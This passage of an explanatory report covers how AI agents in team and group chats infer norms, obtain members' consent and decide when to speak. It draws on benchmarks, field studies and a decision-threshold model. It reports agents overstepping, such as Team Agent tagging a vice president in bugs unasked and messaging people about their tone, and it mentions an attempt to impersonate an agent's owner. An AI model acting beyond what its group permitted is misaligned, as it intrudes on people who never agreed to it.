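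Models also respond less reliably to indirect criticism than to direct rebukes. Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, put six models into simulated group chats with three or four characters played by another language model. The characters followed a hidden norm and reacted when the tested model broke it, sometimes with a direct rebuke and sometimes with a less direct response such as an eye-roll emoji, an ironic question, a change of subject or silence. The tested model could post a message, add a reaction or do nothing. It apologised, took back what it had said or changed its manner within three turns after 80.4 per cent of direct rebukes, but after only 61.4 per cent of the times characters mocked it by imitating its wording.

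An apology is weak evidence that a model has understood the norm, because assistants readily apologise for anything someone objects to. The comparison between kinds of sanction is also imprecise, because the characters did not always deliver the kind the scenario called for. The model that labelled the sanctions found the intended kind in only 71.6 per cent of the conversations where the tested model broke the norm. Still, the 19-point gap is consistent with the interviews.

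### LoSoNA's test of inference from precedents

LoSoNA tests a simpler ability that does not require reading sanctions. The model reads a group chat in which members have followed an unstated norm, then writes the next message. Winiarek and colleagues at the company Humalike released LoSoNA in June 2026.

The researchers drew on 22 kinds of norm and 17 kinds of event, such as exam results, bug reports and splitting a bill. Some norms are familiar, such as defending someone who is attacked or naming a risk before agreeing to a plan. Others are deliberately odd: one group answers yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no", and another responds to bad news with sarcastic enthusiasm. A language model generated the chats, and the researchers kept those that they found plausible, that contained clear examples of the norm, and that ended with a message forcing a choice between following it and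 breaking it.

The final set has 38 scenarios, 22 of them in workplaces. Each chat has 20 to 34 messages, of which two or three demonstrate the norm and most of the rest are ordinary talk. In one workplace chat, a developer asks how to bypass the cache on a test build, and a colleague names the file that explains it. Others ask for an exam's pass mark and the time of a software release, and again colleagues only say where to look. In the final message, someone asks which category to use when claiming a study grant. Naming the category would be helpful, but it would break the group's norm of pointing people to the source instead of giving the answer.

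#### The control without demonstrations

A model might follow a norm because it would have written that reply anyway. To reduce this problem, the researchers made a version of each candidate scenario that kept the final message but left out the demonstrations. They gave it to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model, with a plain prompt. If the model's reply complied with the norm, they discarded the scenario.

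The control covers one model, and the others may behave differently. For example, when a member of a running group insults another, Qwen2.5-72B with the plain prompt tells him to stop. The judge passed this reply, but many models would write it without an earlier example from the group. Winiarek and colleagues do not report how the eight models they tested would have scored without the demonstrations, so some of the passing replies may not have depended on precedent.

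#### Four prompts and eight models

Each model answered under four prompts. The plain prompt told it which group member it was and asked for its next message. A second prompt also told it to reply only to the latest message and to use earlier ones just to understand the situation. A third asked it to use the earlier conversation to understand tone, relationships and local habits. The last also mentioned a possible repeated local pattern or norm, but did not name it.

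The researchers collected three replies for each combination, 3,648 in all, and counted a scenario as passed if at least two of the three followed the norm. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the replies, and its judgments matched a human checker's on 85 of 100 sampled replies. The table gives the percentage of the 38 scenarios that each model passed.

| Model | Plain prompt | Reply to latest message | Use local habits | Told of a possible pattern |
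|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 84.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 81.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9 | 31.6 | 28.9 | 36.8 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7 | 26.3 | 21.1 | 23.7 |
| Mean | 33.2 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 46.1 |

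With the plain prompt, models followed the norm in about a third of scenarios on average. Asking them to pay attention to local habits, which is roughly what a sensible person would write when setting up an agent, made no difference overall. Mentioning a possible pattern or norm raised the mean by 13 points, but two models account for most of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 47.4 points and Claude Fable 5 gained 34.2, while the other six gained 3.5 points on average. Among those six, GPT-5.5 passed one more scenario than before and Mistral Medium 3.1 passed four fewer.

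Winiarek and colleagues also counted improvements and regressions separately, since they can cancel out in an average. A recovered failure is a scenario that a model failed with the plain prompt but passed when told there might be a pattern, and a regression is the reverse. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 18 of its 24 failures and Claude Fable 5 recovered 14 of 20, both without regressions. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered seven failures but had three regressions. Mistral recovered two and had five regressions, so it passed fewer scenarios with the hint than without it. Possibly a weaker model picks the wrong pattern when told to expect one, but the researchers did not examine this.

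These counts need some caution because they don't fully agree with the accuracy figures. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, has two recoveries and seven regressions, so its accuracy should have fallen, but it is the same under both prompts. The counts for most other models are off by one or two scenarios. The main result does not depend on the discrepancy, because Gemini's counts match exactly and Claude Fable's differ by one.

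### Ability or default behaviour

During development, Winiarek and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to find earlier messages similar to the final one and imitate how members had responded. With this prompt, scores could come close to the maximum. The researchers left the prompt out of the main results because it tests whether a model can follow an instruction to copy, and they do not report the scores or how each model did.

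Taken with the jump for Gemini and Claude Fable, this suggests that the strongest models can already find the relevant precedents and write a suitable reply. But unless told to use the precedents as a guide, they often reply as a general-purpose assistant would, with sympathy, a full answer and an offer of help. The hint helped the other models little, and without separate scores for the copying prompt, it is hard to say whether they missed the pattern or detected it but still replied as usual.

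SCENE gives further evidence of strong defaults. Its norms come in opposite pairs, so a model that always behaves the same way will follow one norm in a pair and break the other. Models complied 99.3 per cent of the time when the group used informal address but only 64.3 per cent when it used formal address. They complied more often where members expected a written reply (97.1 per cent) than where a reaction was enough (82.6 per cent), and more often with a norm of long answers than with one of short answers. An agent with these defaults would tend to write too much, and too informally, in groups with the opposite norms.

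SCENE also tested whether models followed a norm better after seeing more examples of it. For each conversation in which a model broke the norm, Jacniacki and Bilski counted how often other characters had demonstrated it before the first breach, and compared this with the share of the model's later actions that were breaches. More demonstrations were modestly correlated with fewer later breaches for Claude Opus 4.7 (−0.33) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.24). For the four open-weight models, which are released for anyone to run, the correlation was close to zero. A model may see more demonstrations before its first breach partly because the norm already suits it, which would produce a correlation without any learning. But this should have affected all six models, and the correlation appeared in only two.

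The agreement between SCENE and LoSoNA is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The same company produced both, two researchers worked on both, and Gemini models judged both. SCENE's paper also needed more checking before release, since it reports 21,952 valid combinations of its categories when those categories allow only 15,288.

A model that carries on as usual without a hint may be behaving quite reasonably. In the Bayesian example, two precedents for an unusual norm raise its probability from 5 per cent to only 35 per cent. A prompt that mentions a possible norm raises the starting probability. If it rose to 50 per cent, the same two precedents would take it to 91 per cent. On this reading, the hint gives the model information about the test rather than teaching it to look for a norm.

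In LoSoNA the hint is always right because all 38 scenarios contain a norm, so the score doesn't penalise a model that infers norms where none exist. In a real team, two replies are often similar by coincidence, and an agent told to copy precedents would treat such coincidences as norms. Someone setting up an agent could reasonably add a sentence about local patterns to its prompt, since this takes almost no effort and helps some models a great deal. But they should test it on the model they intend to use, and include conversations that contain no norm.

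### What the scores can't tell a builder

LoSoNA is small enough that one scenario changes a model's score by 2.6 percentage points. Most norms appear in only one or two scenarios, so the results cannot show which kinds of norm are difficult for models. The 95 per cent interval for Gemini's gain runs from 31.6 to 63.2 points, which is precise enough to establish a large effect on these scenarios but not to rank models whose scores are close.

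The chats are also synthetic and in English, and each tests a single norm. A real team has many norms, and they can conflict. Marta's colleagues value privacy when someone makes a mistake, but presumably also value speed when a client is about to act on a wrong figure. An agent in a real team would have to find its precedents in months of messages, whereas LoSoNA supplies a chat of about 27 messages.

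Using a Gemini model to screen the scenarios may have inflated Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement. The screening kept scenarios that a closely related model failed by default, which may have lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score with the plain prompt and left it more room to improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the judge. But Claude Fable 5, which was involved in neither the screening nor the judging, improved nearly as much, and the pattern of results stayed the same when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the replies instead. So the screening probably does not explain the main finding.

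For a proactive agent, LoSoNA's most important limit is that it tests only replies. The model must answer a message that somebody has just posted inviting a response, and it cannot stay silent, wait, or send a private message. SCENE allows silence and reactions, but it gives the model a turn after nearly every event in the chat, and its conversations last at most eight turns. A high score on either would show that an agent can suit its manner to a group once it has decided to speak, but not that the group wanted to hear from it.

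Winiarek and colleagues tested models that were available by mid-June 2026, and there seem to be no published LoSoNA scores for later ones. Newer models may well do better with a plain prompt. Other recent tests measure different skills. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues' *NormAd* tests whether models can apply what they are given about a culture. The models judge whether behaviour is socially acceptable in situations based on the etiquette of 75 countries, with guidance that ranges from abstract values to an explicit norm. An agent in a team of eight first has to work out the team's norm, which won't be in a guide to national etiquette.

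### Whose norm it is

Even a correctly inferred norm may apply only to people in certain roles. One team in Qadri and colleagues' study found that Team Agent had tagged their vice president in 16 engineering bugs without being asked. Engineers expect colleagues to tag them in bugs they may have to fix. A vice president is formally part of the team but does not fix its bugs, so the tags only added noise. Qadri and colleagues conclude that the agent mistook being in the organisation for taking part in the workflow.

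The study does not establish how the agent chose whom to tag, but following precedents could easily lead to the same mistake. A log of bugs with team members tagged in them supports the rules "tag a member of the team" and "tag the engineer responsible for this part of the code" equally well. The rules differ when the agent considers tagging a team member who isn't an engineer. To tell them apart, the agent has to know each person's job and notice who never gets tagged. If the vice president didn't respond to the tags, as a busy executive might not, the agent would also have had little sign that anything was wrong.

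Whether an action is acceptable can also depend on who does it. A team lead can question a colleague's figures in the channel because checking them is part of the job, but a new member who did the same would seem presumptuous. A precedent is therefore more useful if the record includes the roles of everyone involved.

An agent has its own role in the group, so it is often unclear which members' precedents apply to it. LoSoNA avoids this question by giving the model a name, a short biography and a place in the group as an ordinary member, such as a student called Jian in the exam chat. A real agent is not a student, and members who tease each other about their marks might find the same joke unpleasant coming from software. In the Team Agent study, some participants liked the agent's emojis and attempts at humour while others objected to them, although their human colleagues presumably used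 emojis and made jokes often. One participant wondered whether the norm against interrupting should apply at all to a system that always had the right answer.

A norm can also conflict with what a particular member wants. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested how models handle such conflicts. In one example, a user who prefers honesty asks whether to correct a coworker publicly, although local norms favour indirect feedback. The paper found that models vary in how rigidly they enforce the cultural norm. If Marta had told two agents that she would rather hear about mistakes immediately and in public, they might still treat her differently, even if both had correctly inferred her team's custom.

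More precedents would not resolve this kind of uncertainty. The log in Marta's team might eventually show that people correct each other in private. But if the team has never had an agent, the log contains no example of what members expect from one, so the agent or the people who set it up would have to ask.

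## Asking the group and getting its permission

Someone who wants to know whether Marta's team would accept corrections from an agent can ask the team. Norm elicitation means asking members what a norm is, through settings, questions, polls or discussion. Asking is also a way to get the team's permission, which can't be done just by watching. A log might show that colleagues message each other about mistakes, but not that any of them has agreed to receive such messages from software.

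### What Koala's users wanted to control

In *Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations* (2025), Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues studied what people want to control about an agent in their group. Their agent, Koala, joined brainstorming sessions in Slack at IBM, where the researchers work.

In the first study, small groups of IBM employees brainstormed without Koala, with a version that replied only when someone addressed it, and with a proactive version. The proactive version drafted replies to messages, used the same language model to score how much each draft would add to the conversation, and posted the drafts that it scored as valuable. Fixed rules could override the score, so Koala always replied to messages that named it and stayed quiet when a message named another participant.

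Participants preferred brainstorming with Koala to brainstorming without it. They liked its ideas and the way it kept the conversation moving. But they said the proactive version interrupted and overwhelmed them, and they disliked it when Koala seemed to dominate. The scoring method may partly explain this, because it rated each draft by what that draft would add. A small group trying to think can get too many messages even when each one is worth reading.

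The same participants returned for a second study of Koala II, which had a newer model, revised prompts and a settings panel that anyone in the group could use. They noticed that it timed its messages better and kept to the topic. They found the controls very useful, but also wanted to control things that the panel left out. From the two studies, Houde and colleagues listed what a group may need to settle: when the agent responds, what it contributes, where its response appears, and who can change its behaviour and how.

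Because the model and the panel changed together, the second study can't show how much of the improvement came from giving people control. Brainstorming groups are also unusually likely to welcome an agent's contributions, since their goal is to produce more ideas. How much control people want may vary even within one task. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) found that participants wanted to keep control of the AI except in stages they considered boring.

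### Six ways to ask

The table compares six ways a team can settle the items on that list and shows what gets left out if a single administrator answers for everyone.

| Method | What it reveals | Cost to members | Who or what is left out if one administrator answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions at installation | Where the agent may go and what it may read | A few minutes for one person | Everyone else, including the people it will message |
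| Settings for frequency and type of message | How much people want, on scales the designer chose | Seconds, once they find the setting | Members who dislike the setting but can't change it |
| Poll | How opinion divides on a question someone has thought of | About a minute each | The minority, whose size nobody learns |
| Written code of conduct | What the team will defend openly, and who answers for the agent | Hours of drafting, then upkeep | Junior members, who get rules they never discussed |
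| Group discussion | Reasons, exceptions and disagreements | Four hours of work for eight people who meet for 30 minutes | Exceptions that only other members know about |
| Confirmation question about an inferred norm | Whether a pattern the agent noticed is a real norm | Seconds for each person it asks | Members who follow the custom but see it differently |

One person often answers for the whole group. According to Slack's help page *Work with AI agents in Slack*, members can install apps by default, so whoever installs an agent first may answer the installation questions for the whole team. Guru, a company that sells an agent for Slack, lets administrators choose for each channel whether the agent answers everything or only messages that mention it. In *Tune how your Slack agent joins the conversation channel by channel*, Guru presents it as an advantage that "Regular users do not configure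 anything". This saves members' time, and an administrator can probably tell that a support channel needs more answers than a general one, but is unlikely to know, for example, that one colleague dreads being corrected in public.

A majority vote suits decisions that affect the whole channel better than those that affect one person. Everyone has to scroll past the agent's posts, so a vote is a fair way to decide how often it posts, as when members of PaperPing's channels chose daily or weekly recommendations. But it is a poor way to decide whether the agent may correct Marta in public. If five of her colleagues would not mind being corrected in public and three would, the agent can treat each of them as they prefer.

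Group discussion brings out reasons that a poll misses, but it favours confident and senior people. The students Rashidi and colleagues interviewed mostly avoided confronting each other, and a junior employee may be just as reluctant to contradict a manager who likes the agent. An anonymous poll before the discussion can show whether people disagree. The group can then write the results into a code of conduct. One participant in the Team Agent study suggested a code that sets rules for agents across the organisation and lets each team add its own. Qadri and colleagues propose that teams also use such rules to reserve some actions for people and to keep some spaces free of agents.

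The wording of a confirmation question can easily bias the answer. If the agent asks "I've noticed that people here correct each other privately. Should I do the same?", members may say yes just to be polite. A more neutral version is "I found a wrong total in a report. Should I tell the author, post it in the channel or leave it?" The agent should also record who answered, because one member's answer may be mistaken or even an attempt to teach it a false norm.

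### Turning answers about cases into rules

People can agree on a principle and still disagree about what it requires. Everyone on a team might want the agent to "correct important mistakes politely", while half of them imagine a private message and the other half a reply in the channel. The agent can uncover this disagreement by asking about a specific case.

*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) is a system built around such cases for communities on Discord, a chat service. Members write instructions for a shared bot in ordinary language. Each instruction has a trigger (when the bot should act) and an action (what it should do). In one example, someone advertises a paid study in the wrong channel, and the bot suggests posting it in the recruitment channel. Kuo and colleagues contrast this with Koala II's panel, which had four fixed settings, such as proactiveness (high, medium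 or low), and no way to describe the desired behaviour in detail.

When a member proposes an instruction, Botender generates test cases that each show a message and the bot's actual reply. It looks for three common weaknesses in instructions: ambiguous wording, overly narrow wording, and effects on the community that the writer may not have foreseen. As an example of such effects, Kuo and colleagues cite bots that reverted suspected vandalism on Wikipedia and unintentionally discouraged new contributors. Members give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, revise the instruction, and vote on whether to put it into use. By default, an instruction needs three votes in favour.

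A team could begin with a short set of cases of its own:

- A colleague posts a report with a wrong total. Should the agent reply in the channel, tell the author privately or do nothing?
- A colleague gives a client the wrong date in a shared channel. Should the agent correct it in front of the client? What if the client is about to book travel?
- Someone's question has gone unanswered for four hours, and the agent finds an answer in a two-year-old document. Should it post the answer?
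- Two colleagues have exchanged twenty messages about a design. Should the agent suggest that they meet?
- A task is a day late. Should the agent remind its owner, and where?
- One member tells the agent to stop posting summaries, and another says they rely on them. What should it do until the team decides?

Suppose the team decides that the agent should not correct a date in front of a client. Someone writes the trigger as "a colleague gives a client a date that differs from the project plan" and the action as "send the colleague the plan's date privately, and post nothing in the channel". The team can test this rule on a few messages. If Priya tells the client the 14th when the plan says the 12th, the agent should message Priya. If she asks the client whether the 14th would suit them better, the agent should do nothing, because she is proposing a change. But the 14th still differs from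 the plan, so the agent may message her anyway, which would show that the trigger is ambiguous. If she quotes the wrong price, the rule does not apply, and the team has to decide whether it meant the rule to cover only dates.

Later, someone may add that the agent should alert the account manager if the client is about to act on the wrong date. The team should then rerun all the earlier cases, since a change that fixes one case can break another. Software engineers call this regression testing, and Botender does it automatically with the cases members have saved.

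In an online experiment, participants found Botender's cases better than ordinary test cases at revealing ways to improve a bot and more likely to bring out disagreement. In a five-day trial, members of six Discord communities then used Botender to adapt the bot to their own needs and norms. These results support asking about cases, but five days is too short to show whether the rules would keep working once the novelty wore off. This first version of Botender handled one message at a time, so it could not apply a rule about a question that had gone unanswered for four hours. Three votes, which may be a majority in a small team, may also be a tiny fraction of a large server, where by default only administrators can see the channel for discussing the bot.

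### When answers and behaviour disagree

People may say they want reminders and then ignore every one. When asked a general question, they imagine a useful reminder at a convenient moment, and some answer the way they think a conscientious colleague should. Their behaviour can also be misleading, because someone who ignores a reminder may have been in a meeting or have already done the task.

Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, observed 18 pairs of people discussing topics with an AI agent. Participants liked having a control that moved the agent out of the conversation but seldom used it, so a designer who looked only at usage might remove it as unnecessary. Without it, pairs managed the agent by talking to it, for example by telling it to wait its turn. How much they did this depended partly on how polite and helpful they found the agent. People who hesitate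 to interrupt a courteous agent may put up with more messages than they want, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that they are satisfied.

What members say and what they do can each be used to check the other, if the team compares them on the same kind of event. Suppose Marta's colleagues say that public corrections are fine, but after the agent makes four, three of the people it corrected delete their original messages within minutes. Whoever looks after the agent should mention those occasions and ask again. Asking can also correct a conclusion drawn from behavior. In the team that answers messages at eleven at night, a single question would show that most members dislike the habit.

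When someone has refused something, the agent should give more weight to what they said than to how they behave. If Marta has said that she does not want private messages, the agent should not take her quick replies to colleagues as a sign that she has changed her mind. If she agreed to private messages but never answers any, the agent can reasonably send fewer. She can ask for more if that guess is wrong, whereas wrongly guessing that she no longer means her refusal would override her decision.

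### What Liv's groups agreed to

A group may also form its rules only after an agent arrives. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes Liv, a personal assistant that Leonardo Borges built using Anthropic's Claude model. Starting in February 2026, he added it to nine of his own group chats on WhatsApp and Signal, which had roughly 15 to 20 people in total. Liv had a name, a picture and its own phone number, and it occasionally spoke unprompted. The study draws on about 16,000 messages from six of the groups and one private chat, and on written answers from 12 members.

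Borges asked each member of one group by name whether they were comfortable with Liv, but introduced it to another group without asking. Members of the Portuguese-speaking group were shy around Liv at first, and some friends set up a separate group to try to break it. Borges and Gill report that each of the six groups they analysed developed its own norms, mostly through ordinary conversation. One member asked Liv for gossip to see whether it had limits, and became more comfortable when it refused. Another objected when Borges discussed how Liv worked, because the discussion spoiled "the magic".

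All of these groups had the same agent and the same owner, so the differences can't come from the product alone. They may come partly from how Borges introduced it. Either way, a single setting for all nine chats would have suited some of them badly.

Borges and Gill also distinguish consent to an agent's presence from consent to its processing of messages. One woman, who had agreed to have Liv in the group, shared a photo of her baby and was hurt when Liv did not react. Nobody had explained that Liv's software would process the photo and might keep information from it in files that only Borges controlled. Borges and Gill contrast Liv with ChatGPT's group chats, which do not use personal memory or create new memories.

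An agent set to stay quiet can still store a group's messages. Liv ran on OpenClaw, software for running agents, which lets a group require a mention before the agent replies. OpenClaw's documentation shows that it still stores messages that don't mention the agent, to use as context. A group therefore needs to decide separately whether the agent may be present, whether it may read everything, what it may keep, and who controls what it keeps. Borges and Gill had a similar gap in their own research. Their first consent request covered the questionnaire but did not clearly cover the chat messages, so they got separate permission from all 13 people whose messages they used.

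Borges has a strong interest in the result, because he built and ran Liv and sells a service based on the same design. He also analysed the messages alone. The members were his friends, who may have found it awkward to refuse, and the study does not include people who declined to join a group with Liv or quietly left. The study shows that groups can settle on different rules for the same agent, but it can't show how many people would rather not have the agent there.

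### Consent and private messages in the Team Agent study

Team Agent's deployment had a more formal procedure. Every member of a team signed an opt-in agreement before the agent joined. A team administrator chose the folders and documents the agent could use by default, and members could add the tag #NoAgent to any message, document or bug they did not want it to read. Teams could also list people who had agreed to private messages, and the agent could then start private conversations only with those people.

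One participant still complained about the agent's private messages: "I don't remember anyone on the team saying we accept being DM'd by it". Another felt that the agent had been "thrust upon us". Qadri and colleagues note that the list depends on how an administrator sets it up and explains it. People may also forget what they signed, or may not have pictured the messages they would get. Showing them a sample message before asking would make their agreement better informed.

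Reactions to private messages also depended on their content. Several participants were shocked when the agent messaged people about their tone, and one said they now felt a "need to be super positive all the time" to avoid its complaints. But another was glad to be told privately that their work had drifted from the team's plan, and a manager could imagine welcoming criticism that no colleague dared to give. In 2022, Do and colleagues had found that private messages to individuals were the most effective and preferred way for an agent to encourage quiet group members to contribute.

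A single yes-or-no question about private messages from an agent is too coarse, because people who want to hear privately about a wrong total may not want software to comment on their manners. A team can ask its members separately about factual corrections, reminders and personal feedback, and leave personal feedback off unless someone requests it.

### Earning autonomy

Participants in the Team Agent study also objected to how much the agent did from the start. One compared it with a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and more freedom after doing them well. Another said of the agent, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". One team had already treated the agent as a new hire, giving it low-stakes tasks in the team's own chat, where people could correct its mistakes. Qadri and colleagues recommend that teams start with tight limits on what an agent does unprompted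 and relax them as it proves competent.

A cautious start would delay discoveries that depend on the agent's freedom to act. Qadri and colleagues found that this freedom produced the agent's greatest successes as well as its worst breakdowns. The agent uncovered one bug in a way that a participant said no human would have tried. The study did not compare teams that started cautiously with teams that did not.

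An agent's abilities are also more uneven than a new employee's. One participant observed that agents can be great at debugging and "still get all the social norms wrong", so good bug reports are poor evidence that an agent should step into an argument. A team can therefore grant autonomy for one kind of action at a time. For each kind, the agent might first act only on request, then draft messages for someone to approve, and finally send them on its own. After a series of good corrections, the team might let the agent send corrections without approval but still review its meeting suggestions.

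### When several people give instructions

Everyone in a team can tell a shared agent what to do, whereas most software takes instructions from one user at a time. A participant in the Team Agent study compared such an agent to an intern with "nine people on the team telling them what they should be doing". The participant also did not know where in the agent's memory a request to respond less would be stored. If a colleague then asked for more updates, neither of them would know which instruction applied.

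The team can settle much of this beforehand by deciding who controls what. Each person could decide how the agent treats them, including whether it may tag or message them. The team could decide what the agent posts in the channel, and the administrator could decide which data it can access. When two members disagree about the channel, the agent could follow the instruction that has it post less until the team votes, since someone who misses a summary can still ask for one. That rule would be dangerous when a warning is urgent, such as when a client is about to act on a wrong date, so the team should list those exceptions. The agent should also record each instruction where everyone can read it, with the date and the name of the person who gave it.

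The agent also has to be sure who is speaking, because a rule about who may instruct it is of little use if anyone can claim to be that person. A member of one of Liv's groups posed as Borges to authorise it to act for him, and Liv caught this by checking the details attached to the message.

### When to ask

Asking the group takes time, and an agent that keeps asking whether it may interrupt disturbs people each time. But the questions take little time if the team asks most of them at once. Suppose eight people each spend 30 seconds on each of the six cases above, for a total of 24 minutes. If the agent posts five unprompted messages a day and each takes 15 seconds to read, the team spends ten minutes a day reading them. If the answers let the agent drop a quarter of those messages, the team recovers its 24 minutes in about ten working days.

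A reasonable schedule would be:

1. Before the agent joins, ask each person about its presence, what it may read and keep, and private messages. Ask the administrator about access to data.
2. In the first week, send the case questions as an anonymous poll, and discuss only those that divide the team, preferably in a meeting that is already in the calendar.
3. Before the agent first does something of a new kind to someone, such as tagging them in a bug, ask that person.
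4. When the agent has inferred a norm but is unsure of it, ask one or two members privately, and only if the answer would change what it does. It could save these questions and send them once a week.
5. When someone objects, stop first. A person who has just told the agent to be quiet does not want a follow-up question, so the administrator can ask later whether the objection applied to one message or to all messages of that kind.
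6. Every three months, show the team its current rules and ask what should change. Ask new members the questions from the first step when they arrive, because nobody else can give their consent.

Between these occasions, the agent will still meet situations that the group's answers don't cover. If it finds a wrong total in Marta's report before the team has discussed corrections, it can message her without polling eight people first, provided she has agreed to private messages about her work.

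## Deciding whether and when to speak

Even if Marta has agreed to private messages about her work, the agent has to decide whether and when to send one about the wrong total. It may have misread the spreadsheet. Marta may already be fixing the figure, or a colleague may be about to tell her.

### The threshold rule

The classic rule for such decisions comes from a calendar assistant. In 1999, Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft program that found dates and events in people's emails and offered to add them to the calendar. LookOut could not be sure that a user wanted this, so it compared the expected value of acting with that of doing nothing. Lecture slides from UBC, the University of British Columbia, set out the calculation, which has four possible outcomes:

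| | The user wants help | The user does not want help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | Useful help | Wrong interruption |
| The agent does nothing | Missed chance | Justified silence |

Let p be the probability that the user wants help. Let B be how much better useful help is than a missed chance, and C how much worse a wrong interruption is than justified silence. Acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is the better choice when

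pB > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (B + C)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If a missed chance to help is as bad as a wrong interruption, the agent should act when help is more likely wanted than not. If a missed chance is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. An agent should therefore warn someone about a wrong price in a contract on fairly weak evidence, but should be nearly certain before it suggests a better chart.

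LookOut could also ask the user first. Microsoft's project page, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, lists deciding when to ask among the program's abilities. This option creates two thresholds for p. The agent does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two and acts above the higher one. Asking makes most sense before an action that is hard to undo, such as sending a client a corrected report. It helps less when the action is only a message, because people have to read the question too.

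### The same rule in a group

LookOut interrupted one person, but a message in a group takes time from everyone who reads it.

Suppose a useful message is worth 10 to one member, and any message costs 1 to each member it does not help. These numbers are invented. In a group of n people, a useful message gains 10 and costs the other n − 1 members 1 each, while a useless one costs all n members 1 each. If p is now the probability that the message is useful, posting it is worthwhile when

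p(10 − (n − 1)) − (1 − p)n > 0

which simplifies to p > n ÷ 11. With two members the threshold is 2/11, or 18 per cent. With eight it is 8/11, or 73 per cent. With eleven or more, no degree of certainty justifies a message that helps only one person.

A private message to the right person has a threshold of 1/11, or 9 per cent, however large the group is. So an agent that is 50 per cent sure should write to the person concerned instead of posting in the channel. The threshold also falls when a message helps more people. If the message is worth 10 to each of k members, the threshold is n ÷ 11k. A message that would help four people in a team of eight therefore has a threshold of 18 per cent, the same as one that would help one person in a pair.

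Adding up gains and losses in this way assumes that a large benefit to one person can outweigh small losses to everyone else. A group may reasonably reject that assumption if the same person always benefits. Nobody can measure the losses this precisely either, so the calculation is more useful for showing which factors matter than for setting an agent's exact threshold for speaking.

### Waiting as a third option

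So far the rule compares speaking now with never speaking. In a chat, an agent can usually wait and decide again a few messages later.

Suppose the agent in the team of eight has a figure that it thinks one colleague needs, and puts the probability of this at 80 per cent. That exceeds 73 per cent, so under the threshold rule it should post. The expected value of posting now is 11 × 0.8 − 8 = 0.8. But the agent will learn more from the next few messages. There is an even chance that someone will ask for the figure, which would make the message certain to help and worth 3. Otherwise the conversation will move on, the probability will drop to 60 per cent, and the agent will do best to stay silent, which is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth 1.5 on average, minus the loss from the delay, so it is better than posting now unless that loss exceeds 0.7.

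Delay can easily do more harm than that, for example when a client is about to book travel for the wrong date. But when nothing is urgent, an agent that uses only the threshold will speak too early, because it posts as soon as the probability is high enough, without considering whether a better moment is coming.

### Where a group's norms enter

Horvitz's model already allowed the value of an unwanted action to vary with circumstances. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a set of notes on Horvitz's paper, Mohanty (2020) points out that this value can depend on the user's attention and on how much of the screen the action takes up. In a group, it also depends on norms.

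In Marta's team, a public correction also embarrasses her. If her embarrassment counts as a harm of 4, the threshold for posting in the channel rises from 8/11 to 12/11, which is over 100 per cent. Even complete certainty about the total can't then justify a public reply, so checking the spreadsheet again would not help the agent. In the team next door, a public correction causes almost no embarrassment, and a wrong total may affect several people, which lowers the threshold further.

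Norms also affect the other quantities. Precedents help the agent estimate how likely members are to find a message useful. The harm from waiting depends on how quickly the group expects an answer, which may be within a minute in a support channel and within a day in a planning channel. A team can state some of this directly. When Marta's colleagues decide that the agent may interrupt to stop a client acting on a wrong date, they are in effect telling it that missing such a chance is very harmful.

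### Written rules for silence

An agent can follow instructions that describe when to speak and when to stay silent, instead of calculating any of this. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the default instructions for OpenClaw, the software that Liv ran on. In a group chat, the agent should respond when someone mentions it or asks it a question, when it can add real value, when a joke fits naturally, or when important misinformation needs correcting. It should stay silent during casual banter, when someone has already answered, when its reply would amount to "yeah" or "nice", and when the conversation is going well without it. If an emoji would do, the agent should use one, and never more than one per message. For its periodic check-ins, the instructions set quiet hours from 11 p.m. to 8 a.m., except for urgent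 matters.

Rules like these take almost no work to write, and members can read and change them. But they leave the difficult judgments to the model, and they can conflict. When Marta posts her report, the agent should correct the total under the rule about misinformation, but say nothing under the rule about conversations that are going well. Neither rule covers sending a private message. The instructions also include the general test of whether a person would send the message in a group chat with friends. That test is sensible for Liv's groups but doubtful for a team with clients.

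Wilson and colleagues ran 13 OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and varied their personalities, models and operating rules. Two agents had extra instructions to be cautious, including not to engage when uncertain. One took part in only four of Moltbook's communities, but the other, which kept no memory between sessions, took part in eleven, more than any other agent. This second agent was also instructed to write short messages, but its messages averaged 93 words, about the same as those of an agent with the default rules. The study did not test whether people welcomed the agents' behavior.

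This may be because every agent also had a separate file with instructions to comment on posts in each session, which contradicted the advice to hold back. Only one agent used each set of rules, so chance could explain much of the result. The researchers also measured what the agents wrote, not how often they stayed silent. Still, someone who adds a rule about silence should check that it doesn't conflict with other instructions to keep busy.

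### Scoring candidate thoughts

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, first tried a common approach to group conversation, predicting who will speak next, and found that it worked badly. When a message was open to anyone, GPT-4o predicted the next speaker correctly 12.1 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent for random guessing. A transcript doesn't show which of the people who stayed silent had something to say.

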